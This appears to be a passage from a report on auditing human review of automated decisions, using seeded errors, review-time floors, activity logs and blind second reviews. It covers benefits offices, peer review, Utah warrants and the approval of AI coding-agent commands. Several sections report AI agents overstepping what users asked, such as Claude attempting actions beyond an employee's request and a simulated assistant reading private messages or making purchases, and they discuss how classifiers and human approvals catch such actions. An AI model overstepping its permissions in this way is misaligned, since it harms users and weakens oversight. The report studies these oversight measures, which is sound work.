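With only 40 seeds, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, so the caseworkers may have missed between 11 and 37 real errors.

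The estimate also assumes that the seeds are as hard to spot as the real errors. If they are easier, the test overstates the share of errors that caseworkers catch and understates the number they miss, however many seeds are used. Suppose the office had made 60 real errors and the caseworkers had caught 30 of them. If the seeds were easy, the same caseworkers might have found 36 of 40. The formula would then give a total of 33 real errors, suggesting that the caseworkers had missed only about three when they had missed 30.

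An office can check the assumption if it has an independent estimate of the system's error rate. Suppose experts re-decide a random sample of the month's claims and estimate that the system made 100 errors that month. The caseworkers' 30 justified overrides then mean that they caught 30% of the errors, half their catch rate on the seeds. The seeds were too easy, unless the experts' sample was too small to give a reliable estimate.

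### What experts caught when journals planted errors

Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes a trial in which researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later survey of the field, nobody found more than five. Christopher Martyn, who worked on the trial, later wrote an imaginary conversation with Socrates about it, in which the editor admits that "quite a lot didn't detect any" (*Peer review*, Martyn, 2011).

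In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues put ten major errors in an invented report of a migraine drug trial and sent it to reviewers at an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the errors on average.

A larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. About 600 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, and those who continued found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). Two researchers scored each review without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely.

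These experts had agreed to read the papers closely, yet they missed most of the planted errors. But their catch rates don't carry over directly to an office, because each paper contained many errors and a reviewer needed only a few to reject it. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the first full account of the BMJ trial, acknowledges that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough. About two-thirds correctly recommended rejecting the first paper, more than twice the share of errors they caught. An office's test with one error in each file would not have this ambiguity.

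There is some evidence that seeded-error tests measure a skill reviewers use in real work. In a 1998 study led by Callaham, 124 reviewers read an invented manuscript with planted flaws. The number of flaws they reported correlated at 0.53 with the average rating editors had given their real reviews, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance, the closest thing in publishing to an override rate, was a poor predictor of how many flaws they found.

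### Setting a fair pass mark

Good reviewers would usually fail a test with a pass mark of 100%. A caseworker who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 seeded errors in a row.

A better starting point is the error rate the office will accept in its final decisions. If the software is wrong 4% of the time and the office will accept a 1% error rate, its caseworkers must catch at least three-quarters of the software's errors (more if they also overturn correct recommendations). The office should then check that people can catch that many. If experienced colleagues with unlimited time catch only 70% of the seeds, ordinary caseworkers can't be expected to reach 75%, and the office needs better software or better evidence in its files.

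Allowing for luck matters most when the office judges individual caseworkers. Suppose the standard is an 80% catch rate, and a caseworker who meets it exactly takes a test with 30 seeds. If the pass mark is 24, this caseworker will fail about 39% of the time. If the office instead follows up only when someone catches 20 or fewer, the same caseworker has a 6% chance of being followed up, while someone who catches only 60% of errors has an 82% chance. In an office of 20 caseworkers who all meet the standard exactly, at least one will probably still score that low by chance, so the sensible response to a low score is to test the caseworker again with a new set of seeds.

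A short course may not help reviewers much. The BMJ trial gave some reviewers a day of training and others a package to study at home. Both groups found about three major errors in the next paper, against 2.13 for untrained reviewers, but six months later there was no clear evidence of a benefit. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a summary of ten trials, found only one that measured error detection, and expressed low confidence in the small improvement in that trial.

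### Gaming the test

Caseworkers who know about the tests have an incentive to identify the test cases. In the BMJ trial, the researchers changed the papers' titles and removed the authors' names, but some reviewers searched for the work and found that it came from published articles. Some of them assumed it must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder for errors.

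An office can make seeded errors harder to recognize by changing them often and restricting who can see the full set, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* advises. It can also check whether the disguise works by occasionally asking caseworkers to guess which of their recent files were tests. If they guess no better than chance, the test is still blind. If they are right most of the time, their scores are weak evidence of how they treat real claims.

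Caseworkers may also look only for the kinds of error that the office plants, as the students in the letter-search experiments tended to do. The office can make this strategy less rewarding by planting many types of error, roughly in proportion to how often each really occurs. If the proportions are right, a caseworker who looks only for the planted types will still catch most real errors.

A harder problem is that testing can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test, and *Blind testing in firearms*, a study from the Houston laboratory, cites research suggesting that this may change how they work. For the same reason, Pistillo and colleagues expect seeded tests to overstate how often reviewers catch problems.

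The journal trial that Godlee reports is a partial counterexample. One of its five groups received the paper in the usual way, without being told about the study, and the groups did not differ significantly. But the peer reviewers had little to lose from a poor score, whereas a caseworker might lose a bonus or a job.

Testing all year round, as airports do, makes any extra vigilance less of a problem. An office that can test for only a month could also give caseworkers a few comparable seeded errors, tell them to look for errors, and compare their catch rate with the rate in the ordinary queue. The protocol in *Known Good, Known Bad* includes this comparison. If caseworkers catch 85% when told to look and 40% in the ordinary queue, they know how to find the errors but miss most of them in their normal work.

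### Cost, deception and blame

Seeds take time to make and review. If each of 30 seeds takes two hours to build and ten caseworkers spend ten minutes on each, the test will take 110 hours that the office could have spent on people waiting for a decision. Having experts re-decide 3,000 claims would take much longer, 500 hours at ten minutes each, and would turn up only about three errors for each caseworker. Sharing seeds saves money but makes leaks more damaging, so a small office may do better to score the group as a whole rather than individuals.

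The risk to claimants depends on how the tester makes the seeds. Changing the recommendation on a live claim puts the claimant's money at risk if the hold fails, and delays their decision even if it works. Using a disguised copy of a closed claim avoids both problems, but the tester must remove identifying details.

People may also resent being deceived. Martyn recalls that some reviewers in the 1998 trial felt tricked and wrote angry letters when they learned what the journal had done. In the BMJ trial, reviewers had to consent first, and only 609 of the 1,256 people assessed took part. Volunteers may be unusually diligent, and reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

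An employer can avoid most of the deception by telling caseworkers that tests take place and what happens to the results, and concealing only which cases are tests. Airports already do this. Caseworkers may still dislike the arrangement, but they will not discover months later that their manager had been secretly testing them.

The most serious objection is that managers may punish caseworkers for conditions the managers created. Martyn's Socrates teases the editor for giving untrained people a difficult job and then proving that they were bad at it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists a manageable caseload among its expectations, and a seeded test can help show how large a caseload is manageable.

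To find out whether workload is causing missed errors, the office can vary how many claims it assigns each day and compare the catch rates. If the same caseworkers catch 85% of seeded errors on days with 40 claims but 55% on days with 80, workload is the likely cause, and disciplining the lowest scorers would not fix it. The office could hire more staff or have caseworkers review fewer claims more carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes the untested hypothesis that, when volumes are high, auditing a sample afterward catches more errors than requiring a person to approve every action. An office could try both arrangements with the same seeded errors if it held back the decisions until the audit was complete.

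## Seeded errors in tests of people who review AI

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Before it takes a step that could do damage, it can show a permission prompt, which the programmer approves or rejects. Some programmers answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, most of them probably for harmless commands. Their job is much like the benefits caseworker's, but they have far less time per case. Researchers have begun to plant dangerous commands among the prompts to see who notices them.

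### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, would stop showing most permission prompts by default. Instead, a classifier (a second AI model) would check commands and block those it flagged as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers.

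A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it could do no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is plausibly between about 11.6% and 15.8%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, and its block rate was no lower late in a session.

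The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but a different mix of testers could explain some of it. Testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of reviewer command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

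| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught here only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Someone who saw only a handful of prompts a day might be more alert than these testers, but even their early catch rate of 17% is low.

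### What a rejected prompt means

Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone can't show that, but the catch rate from the experiment and the formula for the override rate, r = e·c + (1 − e)·f, make it possible to check what the other 3% might be.

If real users caught dangers as often as the testers did, and every rejection were a caught danger (f = 0), the formula would reduce to e = r / c. That gives 3% ÷ 13.6%, so about 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous.

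It is hard to believe that 22% of commands are dangerous and that the classifier blocks 89% of them, because a session with just 20 commands would then include at least one block about 99% of the time. At Gusto, a company that uses the classifier, only about 10% of sessions include a blocked command.

Most rejections must therefore be something other than caught dangers. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, caught dangers would make up 0.14% of all prompts, and more than 95% of rejections would fall on safe commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and their answers suggest why people reject safe commands. Two-thirds of those asked said they were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task, and some described interrupting the agent to redirect it. A programmer may rightly reject a safe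 command because there is a better way to do the job, but the formula counts that rejection as a false override.

The 22% is a test of an assumption, not an estimate of how many commands are dangerous, and it combines figures from two different groups of people. Real users work on their own projects, know roughly what the agent should be doing and will suffer if it deletes something, so they may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The approval rate is also consistent with users catching all of them, in which case 3% of prompts being dangerous would explain every rejection.

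Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so it is hard to argue that they approve everything they see. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts, and users may find it easier to judge than a command. They may also have more reason to reject a plan, since sending it back is an ordinary way to improve it. The gap between 39% and 3% could come from more careful reading, a larger share of proposals that need changing, or both.

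The approval rate for prompts has also risen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, put it at 93%. If the company counted the same way both times, the rejection rate fell by more than half in five months. The agent may have proposed better commands, or its users may have grown less careful (a third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had).

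Both figures also leave out the commands that nobody had to approve, which an auditor who looked only at the approval log would miss. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

Anthropic sells the product whose prompts it was replacing, and the experiment helped justify the replacement, which is a reason for an independent group to repeat it. But the design has strengths. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and the vendor, not Anthropic, recorded their answers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so nobody could learn from one how to spot the next.

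Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study also can't show whether some testers were better than others at catching them. The result would be the same if every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of catching a dangerous command, or if one tester in seven caught every such command and the others caught none. An employer might redesign the prompts in the first case and change how it chooses or trains reviewers in the second. Giving each tester several planted commands would have helped to distinguish the two cases, but it might have alerted the testers.

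The setting could bias the result in either direction. The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose work is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

The most important missing number is the testers' false-override rate, since even people who refuse prompts at random catch some dangerous ones. If the testers refused 3% of ordinary commands, as real users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. That would mean they could tell the two apart, but only weakly, because dangerous and ordinary commands would be only about 0.8 standard deviations apart in the bell-curve model of suspicion described earlier.

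In an earlier report, from March, Anthropic said the classifier had blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff, so it was not catching dangers simply by blocking a lot. It did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee had asked for, missing 17% of them, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so programmers do sometimes catch such actions in real work.

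The March article also acknowledged that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August article still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it changes important production systems. Both statements are compatible with the experiment, which measured how well people review when prompts keep interrupting them, not how well they would review one important change with plenty of time.

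Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in each session from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval on may be doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions.

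In a post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the classifier stops outsiders from hijacking the agent. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would make the quality of the review matter less.

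Other commentary puts some of the blame on the prompts. Hightower (2026), who writes about engineering with AI agents, compares approving an eight-line command that looks like "line noise" to roulette. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

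If testers could not tell what the planted command would do, reading it more slowly would not have helped. This may be why people's accounts of their own care are so much better than the catch rate. Nearly half of the practitioners who answered the question for Salerno and colleagues said they read permission requests carefully, and only a fifth said they approved by default. These were not Anthropic's testers, and they may have overstated their care, but a programmer can also read a command carefully and still misunderstand it.

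### An assistant that does more than its user asked

In an experiment with plainly worded requests, people refused more of the unwanted ones but still allowed many. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise a simulated AI assistant through one scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the scripted tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

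The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones (40%), so their catch rate was 60%. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, which makes their false-override rate 5.9%. Because Yan wrote the script, all the terms of the formula are known. Seven of the 18 actions overreached, so e is 39% and the override rate is 27%.

A real assistant would presumably overreach less often. If 1% of its actions were overreaches and people behaved the same way, they would override about 6.4% of all actions. Only one override in eleven would stop an overreach, and the rest would block something the user needed.

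People disagreed with Yan's script more about some overreaching actions than others. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Without the phone call, the share of overreaching actions approved falls from 40% to 32%.

Approving an overreach may therefore not have been a mistake, since an action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. Yan has some evidence against this explanation from another group in the study. Before the simulated day, participants said which actions an assistant should never take. When the assistant later asked permission to take those actions, members of this group approved 24 out of 56. They may have changed their minds once they saw the request in context, but they were no longer enforcing the limits they had described a few minutes earlier.

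That group of 35 had set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided every action separately (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), but felt no less in control.

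Yan first assigned participants to groups at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group only. The gap was 25 points in the original randomised sample, so the later recruits did not create it. They do not affect the 40% figure either, because everyone in the approve-every-action group came from the original sample.

In a third group of 44 people, an AI model let eight of the necessary actions through and passed the other ten actions to the person. Seven of those ten were overreaching. People in this group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the people who saw all 18 actions. Airport screeners become more suspicious when threats are common, so one might have expected this group to approve fewer. From the description of the study, it appears that nobody told them the model had already picked out the doubtful cases, and ten prompts may be too few for anyone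 to work that out.

The 60% catch rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third were overreaching. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session of technical ones. Yan's participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

### Doctors and analysts who follow the machine

Professional knowledge gives some protection against bad advice, but often not much. A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested 44 doctors who had already completed a 20-hour course on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises it. The doctors worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did.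 Half the doctors had access to error-free suggestions. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions available to the other half.

Patel reports in a newsletter that doctors with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the comparison group, and that the errors affected three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the doctors with the flawed suggestions scored about 23 points lower on the cases with errors.

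A doctor could earn part of the score while accepting a wrong suggestion, and could avoid the error by never consulting ChatGPT, so this result is not a catch rate. The comparison group had good advice, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the loss of any benefit from right ones. A group with no AI would have separated the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations left participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

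The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to automation bias, so a training certificate does not prove that an organisation's review is effective. Patel concludes from the trial that automation bias is "a neurobiology problem" and not one of education, but the trial can't support that. It measured diagnoses rather than anything in the brain, and every doctor in it had taken the training, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done.

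Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, so seeded errors can't test them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, measures deference in such cases. In this trial, 50 professional analysts used a coding agent to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four points in the analysis there were two reasonable choices, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour and make an honest case for.

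The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time. Without its influence, the figure would have been about 50%, since the coin was as likely to land on the option they would have chosen anyway as on the other. None of these choices was wrong, so the 86% does not show that the analysts failed to catch errors. But an analyst who adopts whichever reasonable option the agent favours may well also adopt an unreasonable one that is argued just as well.

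When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If caseworkers must give reasons for approving a recommendation, auditors could therefore end up reading the software's reasons, unless the caseworkers write down their own before seeing what it recommends.

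### What helped reviewers catch more

The best results came from an experiment that changed what reviewers could see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless by themselves but break a rule because of something the agent did earlier. For example, a company tells its agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report" that contains the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only the final request cannot tell that it breaks the rule.

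Eighty unpaid volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The groups saw different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description of the action** | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| **The exact details of the action** | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
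| **Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps** | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, arranged to show what the action would do** | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with the fullest display missed 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 66 for those with the short description. Reviewers with the fullest display also refused more legitimate requests, so greater caution could explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. In the bell-curve model, the distance between safe and unsafe requests grows from about 1.3 standard deviations with the short description to 1.8 with the fullest display, so reviewers also got better at telling them apart.

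Most of the gain came from giving people the facts. The final display put the user's original instruction at the top, then the exact action, then a sentence linking the action to earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate whether the action broke the instruction. After adjustment, reviewers with this display approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who had the same facts in a log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have helped or the difference may be due to chance. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, each group approved seven of 30.

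These reviewers had an easier task than most because half of the requests were unsafe and nobody judged more than 12 after practice. At the same rates, an office with 100 unsafe requests in 10,000 would catch 76 but refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. Each decision also took twice as long as with the short description, which would add nearly half an hour for every 100 requests. An organisation could reserve the full display for the small share of requests that a classifier or a simple rule flags as risky.

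The display's accuracy also depends on the software that fills it in. The volunteers saw correct statements about what each action would do, but when Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately, it detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on the display would have been unlikely to notice the rest.

Arguments against the AI's answer can also help, though the evidence is mixed. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recruited 192 people online to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

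In a second experiment, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, with or without guidance on how to search. Time spent on research did not protect them from wrong answers, even though a log of that research would have looked like careful review.

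## Review time, activity logs and blind second reviews

An auditor who arrives after the decisions have gone out can't plant errors among them, but can still find out how long each review took, which documents the reviewer opened, and whether another person would have decided the case differently. The office's software may already have logged the times and the opened documents, so these take little work to check. A second review takes far more work, but it is the only one of the three checks that can show whether the approvals were right.

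### How fast is too fast

Nobody can assess a document in less time than it takes to read it. An auditor can turn that into a minimum review time, or floor:

floor = words the reviewer must read ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

If a benefit claim contains 1,300 relevant words and a very fast reader manages 650 words a minute, the minimum review time is two minutes. A caseworker who approves the claim after 20 seconds has not read it, unless they already knew what was in it. The assumptions behind the minimum should favour the caseworker, because it is useful only if conscientious reviewers almost never fall below it.

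A review time above the floor is much weaker evidence. The caseworker may have left the claim open while answering email, or may have read every word and then deferred to the software.

An auditor can apply a floor even without individual review times. A caseworker who approves 420 of these claims in a seven-hour day has had one minute for each, so they cannot have read more than half of them. (Similar averages appear in disputes over the insurer Cigna's claim denials and over American immigration appeals, which a later section covers.)

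### Search warrants approved within a minute

Police in the United States usually need a judge's approval to search a home. An officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, or reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Much like the caseworker, the judge reviews someone else's proposal and nearly always agrees, though here the proposal comes from an officer rather than software.

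de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 applications that Utah police submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% in the end. The median review took about three minutes, and judges approved more than 3,000 applications in under a minute, according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026). The approval rates leave out applications that officers withdrew. Counting those, the rates drop to 90% and 97%, as the law professor Máximo Langer notes in a review for Jotwell.

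The study was possible because Utah's system records when a judge opens an affidavit, which de Figueiredo and colleagues believe no other state's system does. If a log contains only the times of the application and the decision, the gap between them includes any time the application spent waiting to be opened. The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes* (2018) reports that judges approved half of the 2016 warrants within ten minutes of submission. For the year from April 2017, for which opening times were available, it reports that judges approved nearly 60% within three minutes of opening them.

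The minimum time needed to review a warrant application depends on how much of the affidavit a judge needs to read, since parts of it are standard wording or describe the officer's career. The next table uses the study's median word counts for approved affidavits. Adults read non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and can scan a page for a particular word at up to about 650 words a minute.

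| What the judge reads | Median length | Floor at 238 words a minute | Floor at 650 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole affidavit** | 979 words | 4 min 7 s | 1 min 30 s |
| **Everything except standard wording** | 791 words | 3 min 19 s | 1 min 13 s |
| **Facts only** | 465 words | 1 min 57 s | 43 s |

The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. In that time, an average reader could read the facts but not the whole affidavit, while a very fast reader could read all of it. The median alone therefore doesn't prove that judges skipped anything important.

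Some of the approvals within a minute are much harder to defend. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it.

The researchers also found almost no correlation (0.069) between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it. Careful readers should take longer over longer documents, but a few affidavits left open for hours can hide this pattern, and the researchers kept reviews of up to 60 hours in their data. When they controlled for other factors, length did have a statistically significant relationship with review time.

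### The reply that simple applications need little time

Todd Shaughnessy, a Utah judge, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) that many of the fast approvals had good reasons. Applications to draw blood from suspected drunk drivers are simple, and he thought judges could read them in under 30 seconds. Officers may also submit as many as 70 affidavits about one crime scene with only a sentence or two changed, in which case he skips to the new part. Sometimes an officer has already explained the case by phone.

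de Figueiredo and colleagues tested some of these explanations. Judges did approve drink-driving warrants faster, in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, but leaving them out raised the overall median by only 21 seconds. Leaving out applications that judges had seen before raised it by three seconds. The researchers also understood from judges that conversations with officers before a decision were relatively rare.

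Repetitive affidavits are harder to rule out as an explanation for the fast approvals. When the researchers removed every affidavit that closely resembled another, the median review time fell slightly instead of rising. However, this also removed the first affidavit in each set, which a judge would have had to read in full. Near-copies were about as common among the one-minute approvals as among approvals in general, which is a better clue, because they should have been more common there if repetition explained most of the fast approvals.

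After the researchers excluded drink-driving cases and resubmissions, 1,863 one-minute approvals remained, or about 6% of all approvals. Shaughnessy's explanations probably account for some of these too. To be fair to the judges, an auditor would set a separate minimum review time for each type of application and, for near-copies, count only the changed words.

### When the clock keeps running

A logged review time is the longest a reviewer could have spent on a case, and it can far exceed the time actually spent. One Utah application stayed open for 126 days. The average logged time was almost 23 minutes, but it falls to nine without the 17 longest reviews. Those 17, about one in 2,000, account for roughly 60% of all logged time.

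KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reports that the Utah judiciary objects to the study's data and methods and puts the average review at about 12 minutes. That need not contradict a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews raise an average but hardly affect a median. An organisation that wants its reviewers to look careful can quote the average, so an auditor should ask for the median and the share of reviews below the floor.

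Reviewers who know about a minimum review time can meet it by waiting. De Figueiredo and colleagues oppose a compulsory timer because it would make officers wait longer without necessarily making judges read more. They think auditing a random selection of judges' decisions would do more good.

Publicity may have a similar effect to a timer. After The Salt Lake Tribune published the first opening times in July 2018, the share of approvals that took under three minutes fell from nearly 60% in one year's data to about half in the next. The share that took under 30 seconds stayed at about 3%. The drop may have occurred because judges read more, left more windows open or received different cases.

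### What the reviewer opened and wrote

An activity log can show how a reviewer used the time. Suppose certain disability claims depend on a medical letter, and a caseworker approved 200 such claims but opened the letter in only 60. The other 140 approvals can't have been based on reading the letter. If the caseworker had opened it in all 200 cases, the log would show that the letter was on screen, but not that the caseworker read it.

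The order of events also matters. A caseworker who opened the letter before the software displayed its recommendation had a chance to form an independent view, but the letter had no influence on the decision if they opened it only after clicking "approve".

Recording scrolling and mouse movements can help detect idle windows, but people can scroll without reading, and staff may resent being watched so closely. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose software that tracks how researchers at AI companies divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output. They warn that employees may have privacy concerns, and that such records leave out mental effort and thinking done away from the screen.

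Written reasons give an auditor something to check, if reviewers write them for approvals too. In Utah, a judge approves a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up, and the system fills in most of the document, while a judge who refuses one explains why. The median refusal took almost seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval, and writing the explanation may account for part of the difference. Auditors can compare the contents of rejected and approved cases only if the office keeps both. Utah had not kept the refused affidavits, so the researchers could not check whether they were also longer.

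In 2019 a group of campaigners and defence lawyers proposed that Utah judges be required to show which part of an affidavit established probable cause. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, judges could highlight the passage, copy it or write it out. This would make approval slightly more work and make the judge look for the passage, but a judge in a hurry could highlight the first plausible paragraph.

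Copied text can also carry mistakes into the decision. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe a case in which an officer filled in a form wrongly and a judge approved the warrant in 39 seconds without changing the officer's wording. The warrant authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" without specifying whose.

An auditor can search for copied reasons with Jaccard similarity, the method the researchers used to find similar affidavits. In its simplest form, it divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for identical texts. If a caseworker gave the reason "income and rent checked, award correct" on 300 files, every pair would score 1. That would justify opening some of the files, but it wouldn't prove rubber-stamping, because similar claims can deserve similar reasons.

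Varied wording proves little either, since a chatbot can write a different paragraph for every file. It helps to ask the caseworker for a fact the auditor can check, such as the date and amount of the payslip that settled the claim. Even then, the caseworker may take the fact from the software's explanation, as the analysts described earlier took their arguments from a coding agent.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the answer

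Michael Drechsel, a Utah court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the important measure was whether judges approved searches without probable cause, not how long they spent on review. He said the courts had seen no sign of such approvals. Steven Burton of the state's association of criminal defence lawyers replied that a judge who doesn't read an application carefully can be right only by coincidence.

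Drechsel is right that a fast approval may still be correct, but courts could easily miss bad ones. Defence lawyers rarely challenge warrants, and one judge had seen only two challenges in six years. If police search someone's home and find nothing, there is usually no criminal case in which to challenge the warrant. To learn how often judges approve bad applications, someone has to re-examine approvals that nobody has complained about.

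In a blind second review, an auditor draws a random sample of approved cases and removes the system's output and the first reviewer's decision. An independent reviewer then decides each case from the evidence. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person settles the case without knowing who gave which answer. Hiding the earlier answers protects the second reviewer from automation bias and makes it impossible to rubber-stamp those answers.

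Suppose the benefits office received 10,000 recommendations in a year, and its caseworkers overrode 100 and approved 9,900. The auditor samples 400 of the approvals. The second reviewer disagrees with 20, and the third person finds that the caseworker was wrong in 12 of these and the second reviewer in the other eight. The estimated error rate among approvals is:

12 ÷ 400 = 3%

An error rate of 3% across all 9,900 approvals would mean about 297 errors. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.7% to 5.2%, or between about 170 and 510 errors.

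If 60 of the 100 overrides were justified, the catch rate is:

c ≈ 60 ÷ (60 + 297) ≈ 17%

Without the override data, the 3% error rate after review would not show whether the caseworkers had done anything useful. The software might have been wrong 3% of the time before review, or it might have been wrong 20% of the time and the caseworkers caught most of its errors.

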